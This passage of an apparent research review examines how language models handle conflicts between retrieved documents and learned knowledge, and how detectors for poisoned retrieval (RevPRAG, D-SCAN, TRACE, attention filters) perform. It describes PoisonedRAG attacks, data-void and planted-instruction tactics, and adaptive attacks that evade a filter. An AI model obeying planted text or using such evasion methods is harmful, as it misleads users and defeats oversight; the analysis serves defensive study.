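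On RAGTruth, a set of hand-labelled responses, the lead is under 2 points. An AUROC of 0.746 means the detector ranks about one in four pairs of responses in the wrong order. Most of the detector's performance comes from the context score. In the version that scores single tokens, the context score alone reached 0.723 to 0.804 on RAGTruth, and adding the knowledge score raised this by only 1 to 2 points. In the segment version, the gain was larger, between 4 and 10 points.

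The detector also needs labelled examples from the setting where it will run. The researchers chose the heads, the blocks and β separately for each model and dataset, and β ranged from 0.1 to 1.8. For Llama 3 8B on RAGTruth, the token version used 30 of the model's 32 feed-forward blocks, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a few late blocks inject the stored knowledge.

More importantly, the method assumes that the document is right. Suppose the model reads the article that names Sydney as Australia's capital and correctly answers Canberra. The answer comes from the weights instead of the article, so H should be high, and the method would flag a correct answer as a hallucination. ReDeEP can help detect which source the model is using, but someone must first establish by other means that the document is correct.

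### Do conflict signals and hallucinations go together?

Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2025), in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested for a link between hallucinations and conflicts in both directions and found almost none. This gives little reason to expect a conflict probe to also work as an error detector.

They first rebuilt the probes of Zhao and colleagues for Llama 3 8B, training them on the name-swapped passages. These probes detected conflicts with about 80% accuracy at layer 13. They then showed Llama questions with answers written by other models, and checked whether the probes fired on the hallucinated answers. The test data came from three collections: 2,401 hallucinated answers in 14 languages, 20,000 dialogue examples and 14,900 examples from fields such as finance and medicine.

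AUROC stayed close to 0.5. Accuracy reached about 65% at a few early and late layers, but fell between layers 15 and 25, where the probes had been good at detecting conflicts. Laraspata and colleagues also tested the reverse, training hallucination probes on Falcon-7B and applying them to the name-swapped passages. Accuracy was again about 50%, with isolated peaks near 55%. A probe on the model's output scores had an AUROC of 0.655 for hallucinations and 0.517 for conflicts.

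There are reasons not to conclude from this that the two are unrelated:

- The researchers assumed that Llama knew the correct answers and never asked for its closed-book ones. A false answer to a question that Llama can't answer contradicts nothing in its weights.
- Llama was reading another model's hallucinations, not producing its own.
- The training prompts contained a passage, and the test prompts contained a question and a proposed answer. Conflict probes often fail on a new kind of text even when the text does contain conflicts.
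- The hallucination probe was weak on its own task, so it had little accuracy to transfer.

The study used one model for each direction, and its result is best read as a limit on today's probes. A conflict probe that works on swapped names can't serve as a hallucination detector without new training and testing. Even with better probes, the link between conflict and error is likely to be weak. A model that knows nothing about a subject can invent an answer with no conflict to detect, and a correct update in the context can conflict with what the model learned without causing an error.

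### When the model adopts a wrong document

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measures both mistakes on the same 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each question comes with a document that contains the answer. The researchers altered that answer by varying amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century and replacing names with slight, significant or comical variants.

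The table covers cases in which exactly one source was right. The remaining replies matched neither.

| Model | Model right: kept its answer | Model right: adopted the document's | Document right: kept its answer | Document right: adopted the document's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 4.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 5.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 7.4% | 86.0% |
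| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 4.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 5.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 4.1% | 79.3% |

Adopting a wrong document was by far the more common mistake. Only the two OpenAI models gave up correct answers over 60% of the time, although the paper's abstract says this of models in general. All six models are now old, so the table is mainly useful for showing how differently models of the same generation could behave. GPT-4o and Claude Opus made equally good use of correct documents, yet GPT-4o adopted wrong ones almost twice as often.

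Models were less likely to adopt larger errors. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document, while the reference answer was 30 mg. When the document gave 45 mg, the model adopted that figure, but when the document gave 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again. A check for implausible values would therefore miss the errors that models are most likely to adopt, and a dose that is 50% too high can still be dangerous.

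A model can also reject an absurd answer without returning to its own. GPT-4o answered that Ivan Rybovalov was born in Kharkiv. When given a document that named his birthplace as "Simpsonsopolis", it answered Simferopol, which was correct. It had apparently recovered the real name from the distorted one.

The model's confidence had a weaker effect. Wu and colleagues measured it as the average probability of the tokens in the closed-book answer. When that probability was 10 percentage points higher, the model followed the document only 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject.

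### Choosing the more confident answer

The system can use that relationship to choose between the two answers. It generates one answer without the document and one with it, then keeps the one with the higher average token probability. In the Canberra example, the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.90 without the article and Sydney 0.85 with it, so the system correctly answers Canberra.

Now suppose a model learned from old text that Andy Jassy runs Amazon Web Services. Without a document, it gives Jassy 0.90. With an accurate article that names Matt Garman, it gives Garman 0.85. The rule wrongly keeps Jassy. The numbers are the same in both examples, so any rule that uses only these numbers and gets one example right must get the other wrong.

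The rule still helps on average if confident answers are more often correct. Wu and colleagues also tested a calibrated version that compares percentiles instead of raw probabilities, because models tended to be much more confident with a document than without one. For example, a closed-book answer at 0.90 might be more confident than 90% of the model's closed-book answers, while an answer at 0.95 with a document might be more confident than only 40% of such answers. The calibrated rule would then choose the closed-book answer, whereas the raw rule would choose the answer with the document.

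The table below shows GPT-4o's results. The paper reports each type of mistake as a share of all cases. Half of the cases had a correct document, so the figures in the last two columns are twice the paper's, to give the rate within each half.

| Rule | Accuracy | Adopts a wrong document | Rejects a right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 61% | 4% |
| Higher probability | 69.3% | 39% | 9% |
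| Higher percentile | 75.4% | 21% | 17% |

Calibration improved accuracy by about 14 points, with similar gains for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The improvement didn't come only from using the closed-book answer more often. When the researchers swapped in closed-book answers at random until the model rejected correct documents as often as it did with calibration, accuracy was only 57.5%.

But the benefit depends on how many documents are wrong. Let w be the share of cases in which the model is right and the document wrong, out of all cases in which exactly one of them is right. Ignoring replies that match neither source, the calibrated rule and no rule make equally many mistakes when:

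0.61w + 0.04 × (1 − w) = 0.21w + 0.17 × (1 − w)

This gives w ≈ 0.25, so the rule does more harm than good if fewer than about a quarter of these documents are wrong. In the test by Wang, Wan and colleagues, the model was right in 47.4% of conflicts with search results, so the rule would probably have helped there. It could easily make answers worse when the documents are a company's well-kept manuals. Half of the cases behind the 75.4% figure had a wrong document, and Wu and colleagues warn that their data contain more errors than a system would meet in ordinary use.

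Confidence is also hard to compare across subjects. These are GPT-4o's closed-book results:

| Subject | Average probability of the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.877 | 57.5% |
| Names | 0.847 | 44.5% |
| Drug doses | 0.818 | 57.8% |
| Years | 0.773 | 54.0% |
| Sports records | 0.498 | 62.8% |
| News | 0.469 | 8.8% |

The model was least sure about sports records and news, so a single confidence threshold would treat them alike, even though the model was most accurate on sports records and almost always wrong on news.

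### Confidently out of date

The news questions concerned events of March 2024 that were mostly absent from GPT-4o's training data, so its low confidence was appropriate. Outdated knowledge is harder to recognise, because the training data may have repeated the old answer many times with no sign that it had changed. *EvoWiki* (2025) separates the two cases by sorting facts into stable, evolved and uncharted ones, and finds that models often give outdated or wrong answers about evolved facts. Whether an answer is outdated depends on the model as well as the fact, so *When Facts Change* (2025) builds its questions from dated documents and adjusts the expected answers to each model's training cut-off, the date its training data end.

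Every deployed model eventually gets the current date wrong. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, and the model disputed that the year was 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet access at first. The model accused Karpathy of trickery, then accepted the date once it could look up current information.

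Both outlets repeat one person's account, but other users described the same behaviour. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer found that the model, in its summarised reasoning, treated a factual text about recent events as fiction set in 2025. In April 2025, a user had reported in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* that the earlier model attributed dates in 2025 to a fault in the computer's clock. These reports show that the error occurs but don't measure how often.

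They also contrast with Jeripity Venkata's tests, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash followed a lone false sentence, usually about a film or book, roughly 97% of the time. A model can apparently accept a false claim about who directed a film yet resist correction about the year, so making it trust context more or less in general would fix one fault and worsen the other. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when the supplied context contradicts real-world facts, and recommends telling it that the context is the only source to trust. That instruction might have settled the argument about the date, but it would also tell the model to accept the article about Sydney.

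*M-TRACE* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues) describes "time-anchor drift", in which a model adopts a wrong reference date early in its reasoning and carries it through the later steps. A model that assumes the year is 2024 could dismiss every accurate document from 2025 as a forgery.

### Can changeability guide the choice?

A system might trust the model on facts that rarely change, such as a country's capital, and the document on facts that often change, such as a company's chief executive. It could use the type of question, or the model itself, to determine which kind of fact is involved. *MuLan* (2024), which introduced the dataset of changeable and fixed facts, reports that probes can detect whether a fact is changeable from a model's internal representations.

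Four examples show how far the rule gets:

| The model has learned | The document names | Kind of fact | The rule chooses | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Sydney | Fixed | Canberra | Yes |
| Andy Jassy | Matt Garman (recent article) | Changeable | Matt Garman | Yes |
| Matt Garman | Andy Jassy (old article) | Changeable | Andy Jassy | No |
| Sydney | Canberra | Fixed | Canberra's rival, Sydney | No |

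The rule gives the right answers for the pair of examples on which comparing probabilities failed. It fails on the third example because knowing that a fact can change shows that one of the sources may be out of date, but not which one. It fails on the last because the model learned something false. The rule would also accept a false report about a new chief executive, since it always accepts the document on such questions.

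A system can't rely on the model to treat changeable facts differently from fixed ones, either, because Dey and colleagues did not find changeable facts consistently easier to override. A model may represent that a fact can change without being more likely to update it.

### What dates add

Dates would fix the third example if the system compares the right ones. *TOKI* (2026), a design for the long-term memory of AI agents, stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, together with its source, a confidence value and two periods, one for when the fact was true in the world and one for when the memory held it. Two facts contradict each other only if they have the same subject and relation, different objects, and overlapping periods of truth.

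By this definition, "Jassy runs Amazon Web Services", true in 2020, and "Garman runs Amazon Web Services", true in 2025, don't contradict each other. The system only has to work out which year the question is about. It also has to distinguish the date it fetched a page from the period the page describes, because a page fetched this morning may describe the world of ten years ago.

In a knowledge conflict, the document can have a date and an author, but the model's closed-book answer has neither. The training cut-off gives the latest possible date for that answer, but the fact behind it may be much older. If the document is newer than the cut-off and concerns something that can change, its date is a good reason to prefer it. If the document is older, the comparison is inconclusive, because the model may or may not have learned about a later change.

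A system given dates may still use them incorrectly. *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness* discusses a test in which a memory holds several contradictory values for the same fact, each with a serial number, and the instructions explain that higher numbers are newer. On simple questions, four published systems scored 54%, 48%, 18% and 7%. On questions that combine several facts, none of 22 systems scored above 7%. The paper argues for using a fixed rule, rather than the model, to apply the ordering, which seems sensible when the order is explicit.

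However, the newer value in this test is deliberately false, and a system scores well by returning it. The test measures whether a system can return the newest value, not whether that value is true. A system following the same rule would also accept a mistaken correction or a planted document with a recent date.

### Sources that are really independent

People who compare search results rely on other evidence too. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) found that 25% of unambiguous questions return conflicting results, and they asked annotators why they preferred one answer over another. The most common reason was that most of the results supported it. Annotators also relied on the trustworthiness of the source and their own common sense, and less often on how recent the information was.

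Majority voting is of limited use in these data because only 29% of the questions with conflicting results had an answer that at least half of the results supported. The dataset also makes it hard to tell how accurate voting is, because annotators chose the "correct" answers, often by majority. In a check of 50 examples, one of the researchers agreed with 88% of those choices.

A search result adds evidence only if it is independent of the others, as Bayes' rule shows. In the search test by Wang, Wan and colleagues, the odds were 52.6 to 47.4 in favour of the document, or about 1.1. If a report from a certain newspaper is three times as likely to appear when the document is right as when the model is, it raises the odds to about 3.3, a 77% probability that the document is right. A second, equally reliable newspaper that checked the fact separately would triple the odds again and bring the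 probability to 91%. If the second newspaper had copied the first, the probability would stay at 77%. The factor of three is invented, but a system could estimate a real one for each source by recording how often that source proved right in earlier conflicts.

Language models don't make this adjustment reliably, since several paraphrases of one claim can sway them more than a single statement does. Adding documents doesn't automatically provide confirmation either. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o four more documents on similar subjects, it adopted the wrong answer in 38.3% of cases, down from 58.2%, but it also used the right answer slightly less often. Claude Opus's adoption of wrong answers fell from 28.7% to 23.7%, while its use of right answers fell from 90.1% to 77.8%. The extra text weakened the original document's influence whether that document was right or wrong.

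Some conflicts remain even when every source is genuine, dated and independent. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues trace medical conflicts to contradictory guidelines and diverging sources as well as to changes over time. If two medical bodies currently recommend different treatments, the newer recommendation isn't necessarily right, and the system needs information about which body's guidance applies to the patient.

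## Does a conflict signal reveal manipulation?

A poisoned document is a text that an attacker plants where a retrieval system will find it, so that the model gives the attacker's answer. A detector of knowledge conflicts might expose a poisoned document that names Sydney as Australia's capital, because that claim contradicts what the model has learned. This approach works only if planted claims usually contradict something the model has learned, the contradiction leaves a measurable trace, and honest text rarely leaves the same trace. The last condition looks doubtful, because an accurate article that names Matt Garman as head of Amazon Web Services also creates a conflict if the model learned that Andy Jassy holds the job.

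Researchers have built several detectors for poisoned documents, and some score well. But the four described here don't compare the document with the model's closed-book answer, so their success doesn't show that a conflict between the two reveals manipulation.

Most of their tests use PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2024. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then has a language model write documents that support it. The attack often fails when honest documents outnumber the planted ones. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) put one planted document among ten retrieved passages, and their five models gave the attacker's answer in 5.2% to 30.0% of cases, depending on the model and the question set.

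### Recognising a poisoned answer from hidden states

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) trained a detector on hidden states at the last token of the prompt, the same position that Zhao and colleagues used for their conflict probes. It records the hidden state at every layer, and a small convolutional network combines these states into one shorter vector.

Training arranges these vectors so that similar cases lie close together. Each step uses three examples: an anchor a, another example s from the same class, and an example o from the other class. With d for distance and m for a fixed margin, the loss is:

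loss = max[d(a, s) − d(a, o) + m, 0]

The loss is zero when o is at least m farther from the anchor than s is. To classify a new case, RevPRAG finds the nearest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

Tan and colleagues report that RevPRAG has a detection rate of about 98% and a false positive rate close to 1%. Across five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and three question sets, it detected between 97.0% and 99.9% of poisoned answers. The false positive rate was at most 2.5% on two of the sets, but ranged from 1.6% to 7.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from several passages. RevPRAG did about as well when the attacker had planted one text per question instead of five, and when the unpoisoned documents contained spelling and grammar mistakes.

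These results depend on which cases the researchers compared. The poisoned class contains only successful attacks, in which the system retrieved planted text and the model gave the attacker's answer. The clean class contains only correct answers from accurate documents. The classes therefore differ in whether the text was planted, whether the text is true and whether the answer is true, and RevPRAG could be using any of these differences. Neither class isolates accurate documents that contradict the model, which are needed to distinguish conflict from poisoning.

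### Attention to each document

D-SCAN, a detector from August 2026, uses attention instead. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, measured how a model's attention is spread over the retrieved documents while it writes its answer. For document k, with L_k tokens, they add up the attention α from every answer token t to every document token j, and divide by the length so that long documents gain no advantage:

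A_k = (1 / L_k) × Σₜ Σⱼ αₜⱼ

They then convert these values to shares that add up to 1, and calculate the entropy of the shares:

w_k = A_k / Σᵢ Aᵢ

H = −Σ_k w_k × log w_k

If five documents each get 20% of the attention, the entropy H is 1.61, the maximum for five documents. If two get 40% each and the other three split the remaining 20% equally, H falls to about 1.27. Ren and colleagues found that entropy was lower when the context contained planted documents, and they call this attention collapse. D-SCAN computes the entropy and several related measures for both single tokens and whole documents, and feeds them into a linear classifier.

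They tested D-SCAN on three sets of questions that require several steps of reasoning. Each question came with five Wikipedia passages, two of which they replaced with PoisonedRAG documents for the poisoned version. The table gives the AUROC of D-SCAN and of two earlier detectors, including ReDeEP, which Sun, Zang and colleagues designed to detect hallucinations, not attacks.

| Detector | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | Musique |
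|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten sampled answers per question | 0.934 | 0.833 | 0.906 |
| D-SCAN, one answer per question | 0.874 | 0.801 | 0.881 |
| ReDeEP | 0.840 | 0.795 | 0.767 |
| RevPRAG | 0.753 | 0.713 | 0.741 |

The headline range of 0.83 to 0.93 requires ten answers to each question. With one answer per question, D-SCAN leads ReDeEP by less than a point on HotpotQA.

Ren and colleagues also report that D-SCAN detects failed attacks, though less well than successful ones. Comparing outputs would miss many failed attacks. An alarm on a failed attack is useful because the planted text is still in the collection and might mislead the model on the next question.

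The cause of the attention collapse is less clear. Ren and colleagues argue that the planted text hijacks the model's attention. A simpler explanation is that a planted document answers the exact question, while each honest passage holds only part of the evidence. A model that uses its context well should attend mostly to a document that answers the question, whether or not the document is true. The choice of questions strengthens this effect, because answering them from the honest passages requires the model to spread its attention across several of them.

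### Why RevPRAG scored so much lower

A detector that catches 98% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1% must have an AUROC of at least 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.97. On HotpotQA, Tan and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B imply an AUROC of at least 0.95, but RevPRAG scored 0.713 on the same dataset in Ren and colleagues' tests. The papers' different performance measures can't explain a gap that large.

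The number of planted documents is not a likely explanation either, since RevPRAG caught at least 97.1% of attacks when Tan and colleagues tested it with two planted texts. Failed attacks are a more likely explanation, because Tan and colleagues left them out, while Ren and colleagues included them in their balanced pairs of clean and poisoned contexts. RevPRAG is designed to recognise poisoned answers, so when the model resists an attack, RevPRAG may correctly classify the answer as clean but miss the poisoned context.

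How many failures would that take? Suppose RevPRAG ranks successful attacks above clean cases 97% of the time but can only guess on failed ones. If f is the share of attacks that fail, its AUROC on HotpotQA would match the reported figure when:

0.97 × (1 − f) + 0.5f = 0.713

This gives f ≈ 0.55, so failed attacks could explain the whole gap only if more than half of the attacks failed. That is possible, because most attacks failed in Choudhary and colleagues' tests, although those tests used a smaller share of planted text.

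The clean cases may differ as well. Tan and colleagues kept only those with correct answers, but a model that reads five passages on a hard question will often answer wrongly without any attack. If RevPRAG partly detects wrong answers, these errors would raise its false positive rate.

Ren and colleagues ran this comparison while promoting a competing method. Their numbers aren't necessarily wrong, but researchers usually know their own method better and tune it more carefully. They also had to adapt RevPRAG, which copies a label from its nearest example and doesn't naturally produce the graded score that AUROC needs. An independent test of both detectors on the same successful and failed attacks would resolve much of the uncertainty. Until then, the 98% applies to RevPRAG on successful attacks that resemble its training data, and the AUROC of 0.71 to 0.75 is a rival group's estimate of its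 performance elsewhere.

### Planted text makes the model more confident

Ren and colleagues found that models become more confident when the context contradicts what they have learned, as when a model has learned that Australia's capital is Canberra and then reads that it is Sydney. They measured confidence by the average probability of the answer's tokens, as Wu and colleagues did in ClashEval. A system therefore can't rely on low confidence as a warning of such a conflict.

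In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answers from poisoned contexts had higher average confidence than answers from clean ones, and their confidence varied less. When Ren and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, the answers from poisoned contexts were also more alike. A detector that flags low confidence or disagreement among repeated answers would therefore flag clean contexts more often than poisoned ones.

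The ClashEval rule, which keeps whichever answer has the higher probability, can also choose a false answer from a planted document. A document that states its claim plainly and in several ways can make the false answer more probable than the closed-book answer.

The size of the effect probably depends on the questions. The clean contexts held only scattered evidence for hard questions, which alone would lower the model's confidence. If an honest page stated the answer as plainly as the planted one, the model might be similarly confident with either, in which case its confidence wouldn't distinguish them.

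### Larger models were not better judges

A system could also ask a language model whether the documents look poisoned. Ren and colleagues tried this with four models and no special training. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B did best, with an AUROC of 0.788 to 0.854 across the three question sets. The larger Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.630 to 0.733, and Qwen3-30B only 0.535 to 0.570. Ren and colleagues suggest that more extensive training in following instructions makes larger models rely too much on the retrieved text.

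Their own figures only partly support that explanation. If each model gave a yes-or-no verdict on equal numbers of clean and poisoned contexts, the AUROC and the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) together determine how often it flagged each kind:

AUROC = (1 + detection rate − false positive rate) / 2

F1 = 2 × detection rate / (1 + detection rate + false positive rate)

Solving these equations for 2Wiki gives:

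| Model | AUROC | F1 | Poisoned contexts flagged | Clean contexts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.854 | 0.851 | 84% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.733 | 0.695 | 61% | 14% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.570 | 0.697 | 99% | 85% |

The 14-billion-parameter model missed more attacks than the 7-billion one, as one would expect from a model that tends to accept what its documents say. The 30-billion model apparently failed in the opposite way, calling nearly everything poisoned. A better prompt might fix this second failure by making the model less likely to call text poisoned.

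Three models are also too few to establish a trend with size. Qwen3 is a newer generation with different training, and Llama-3.1-8B, which is about as small as the best model, scored only 0.525 to 0.536. The result does show that a larger model isn't always a better judge of planted text. It provides little evidence about today's leading models, which are far more capable than these four.

### Contradiction or concentration?

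Choudhary and colleagues built a filter on the same idea as D-SCAN. It calculates how the answer's attention to the retrieved passages is divided among them, as percentages, and then the variance of those percentages. If the variance exceeds a threshold, the filter removes the passage with the most attention and repeats the check. They set the threshold at 26.2 after measuring unmanipulated search results. If nine of ten passages get equal attention, the filter acts when the tenth gets more than about a quarter of the total.

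The filter often works well. In one test, planted text made Llama 2 give the attacker's answer 88.2% of the time, and filtering cut this to 1.6–5.0%. It was less reliable with a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, where one version of the filter slightly raised an attack's success rate, from 17.0% to 20.3%. When there was no attack, the filter removed some useful passages, and accuracy fell by about 4 to 6 points on average.

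This procedure does not check whether a passage contradicts what the model knows. Choudhary and colleagues assume that planted passages are a minority, that the genuine ones agree, and that at least two genuine passages support the right answer. They note that if only one genuine passage contains the answer, it may receive the most attention and the filter may discard it.

In ordinary use, a search often returns one relevant document among several less relevant ones. Suppose a search for the head of Amazon Web Services returns one recent article naming Garman, which the model should use, and four about other parts of the company. If the recent article gets 80% of the attention and the others 5% each, D-SCAN's entropy is about 0.78, well below the 1.27 in the example with two planted documents. D-SCAN would therefore rate the legitimate answer as more suspicious than the attack. With only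 one retrieved document, the entropy is always 0, so it can't help detect manipulation.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a detector that looks for the opposite pattern. TRACE estimates how strongly each word in the retrieved documents influences the model, and raises an alarm when the same influential words recur in several documents. This suits attacks that plant several texts with the same message. In a balanced setting, TRACE caught about 88% of attacks on average, with a false positive rate of 13%.

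But honest documents also repeat each other when they are right. Chen and colleagues collected 17 sets of honest passages in which at least three supported the correct answer, and ran TRACE on them with three models. The false positive rate rose to 39% (20 of 51 runs). In 16 of the false alarms, the word TRACE picked out matched the correct answer. Seventeen questions are too few for a precise rate, but Chen and colleagues conclude that TRACE detects recurring influence but not whether the agreement is honest.

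A single honest source can therefore trigger a detector based on concentrated attention, and several honest sources can trigger one based on repetition. The next table shows the expected results for five retrieved documents. The attention entries are predictions, since they depend on the documents' wording and on the model.

| Retrieved documents | Contradict the model? | Attention concentrated? | Manipulation? |
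|---|---|---|---|
| One planted page naming Sydney, four general guides to Australia | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| One recent article naming Garman, four about other parts of the company | Yes | Probably | No |
| One encyclopedia page naming Canberra, four about Australian wildlife | No | Probably | No |
| Five planted pages naming Sydney | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| One planted page about an invented product, four unrelated pages | No | Probably | Yes |

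Neither contradiction nor concentration matches the last column. Testing a detector on all five kinds of context would show which of these properties it responds to. The published tests of D-SCAN compare contexts like those in the first row with ordinary clean ones, and in that comparison contradiction, concentration and manipulation tend to occur together. RevPRAG reads the full hidden state, which can carry information about a conflict, so it might respond partly to contradiction. Finding out would require the same test.

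### False claims that contradict nothing

A planted claim can't conflict with a model's knowledge if the model knows nothing about the subject. In early 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. The page cited a South Dakota contest that never happened. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, according to Germain's account in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. No model had learned who won that contest, so the page had no closed-book answer to contradict.

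A reporter at Business Insider later tried to take the title with a page about another invented contest, and failed. Germain suspects that his own claim had gained support from other pages that mentioned it, including his BBC article, which said the claim was false. If he is right, debunking a claim can make a chatbot more likely to repeat it.

Two measurements from October 2026 show that this result was not a fluke. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 data voids, which are topics on which the web has little or no reliable information. They published one page on each and put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Material from their pages appeared in 31% of responses, including a few that only listed the link. Only 26.8% of the responses that cited or used a page contained a warning, so roughly a fifth of all responses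 passed on its content without one. Wording the questions sceptically helped only slightly.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, invented a concept that had never appeared on the web and wrote about it on public platforms. Eight of ten AI search services cited their posts within seven days. Citing a post is not the same as accepting its claims, but marker phrases from the posts also appeared in the text of up to 65.7% of later responses.

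A page like the hot-dog ranking might change the model's output a great deal, but so would an honest page about a new product, a local restaurant or this morning's news. A conflict detector with a threshold low enough to catch the ranking would also flag many of the pages people use web search to find.

A conflict signal can become less useful for detecting manipulation over time. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports on bixonimania, an eye condition made up by the Swedish medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team. In early 2024 they put out blog posts and two mock research papers about it, one of which stated that the whole paper was invented. By April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the disease as real. So soon after publication, the chatbots may have found the texts by searching. But if later models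 learn the claim from their training data, it becomes part of their parametric knowledge. A planted page about bixonimania would then match that knowledge, and an accurate article exposing the hoax would trigger the conflict signal.

Some influence campaigns may not need false facts, because a one-sided selection of arguments can sway a reader or a model without contradicting any fact the model has learned. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a fake American think tank that published more than half a million words in nine days to make chatbots produce pro-Israel arguments. According to a researcher at the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm created the site with money from the Israeli government. The column documents the attempt but doesn't show that any chatbot changed its answers.

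### Planted instructions and attackers who adapt

Planted text can contain an instruction instead of a claim. A hotel might add text to its web page telling AI systems to recommend the hotel. The instruction is neither true nor false, so it can't contradict what the model knows, and a conflict detector wouldn't be expected to respond to it.

Detectors based on attention may do better here. Choudhary and colleagues found that planted instructions and planted falsehoods left comparably detectable traces, and the fall from 88.2% to a few per cent in Llama 2 was for planted instructions. This is also the clearest sign that their filter doesn't depend on contradiction. However, they tested only instructions meant to make the model give a particular wrong answer, not those with other aims, such as getting it to reveal private data or change its style.

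An attacker who knows about a detector can try to avoid it. Choudhary and colleagues simulated this by altering planted passages until they attracted less attention but still changed the answer. Up to 35% of these attacks succeeded despite the filter, though this estimate is rough because they tested only 20 questions per dataset. The attacks also required full access to the model and the other passages, as well as up to 10,000 seconds of computation per question, so few real attackers could use them at present.

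One argument is that the defender has a lasting advantage when planted text is rare, because a few passages can change the answer only if they have unusual influence on it. This seems right when honest passages support a different answer. When they don't, the planted page needs no unusual influence, because a model that repeats the only relevant page is working normally. An attacker may therefore find it easier to choose an obscure subject than to disguise a false claim about a familiar one.

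### False claims pressed in conversation

Users can introduce false claims themselves and repeat them when the model disagrees. The closest evidence comes from the 2026 experiments by Jeripity Venkata and by Du, Wastl and colleagues. Neither had a user insist over several turns, so they can't show whether repetition weakens the model's resistance. The effect of paraphrased claims in the tests by Li, Zhou and colleagues suggests that repetition might weaken it.

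Attention to documents is no help in this setting, because there may be no documents. A conflict probe could in principle be used, but it would have to work on chat messages after being trained on passages. The probe's task also changes during the conversation, because once the model has written that Australia's capital is Sydney, that reply becomes part of the context and supports the false claim in later turns. A system could still find the conflict by asking the model the question again in a new conversation, where it would presumably answer Canberra.

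Even a perfect conflict signal would not reveal the user's motives. A user who insists that Sydney is Australia's capital may be testing the model, trying to manipulate it, or mistaken. The user may also be right, as Andrej Karpathy was when he told Gemini 3 that the year was 2025.

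## Could a conflict alarm work in a deployed system?

The value of an alarm depends on how many of its warnings are real. Suppose a detector catches 98% of poisoned answers and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, which is about what Tan and colleagues reported for RevPRAG on successful attacks. Suppose also that one answer in 10,000 is poisoned. This last figure is an assumption, and the share of warnings that are real depends heavily on it.

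A million answers would then include 100 poisoned ones. The detector would catch 98 of them, but it would also flag 1% of the 999,900 clean answers, which makes 9,999 false alarms:

P(poisoned | alarm) = 98 / (98 + 9,999) ≈ 0.97%

Only about one alarm in 103 would be real. At two minutes per alarm, a person would need about 337 hours to check them all.

Checking the flagged answers a second time, or narrowing the scope, can improve this a great deal. The table uses the same assumptions, and the same 98% detection rate for the second check.

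| Set-up | Answers screened | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1,000,000 | 98 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Second check that repeats 1% of the false alarms | 1,000,000 | 96 | 100 | 49% |
| Second check that repeats 20% of the false alarms | 1,000,000 | 96 | 2,000 | 5% |
| One detector on the riskiest 1% of answers, which include all 100 poisoned ones | 10,000 | 98 | 99 | 50% |
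| The same, but the riskiest 1% include only 50 poisoned ones | 10,000 | 49 | 100 | 33% |

The second row applies only if the two checks make unrelated errors. Two detectors that respond to contradiction would both flag an accurate article about the new head of Amazon Web Services, so the third row is more realistic for them. A check on who published the page would be more independent. Narrowing the scope helps only if the operator can guess where attacks will come from, and in the last row half of the poisoned answers are never screened.

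Even a perfect conflict detector would have this problem. In the search test by Wang, Wan and colleagues, the model's knowledge and the retrieved text conflicted in 19.2% of cases. At that rate, the detector would raise 192,000 alarms per million answers, at most 100 of them involving poisoning. A conflict alarm is therefore better suited to showing that two sources disagree than to catching attackers.

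### How common are conflicts in ordinary use?

A search of work published up to early December 2026 found no measurement of how often retrieved text contradicts a model's closed-book answers in live traffic. The available field data cover other kinds of disagreement.

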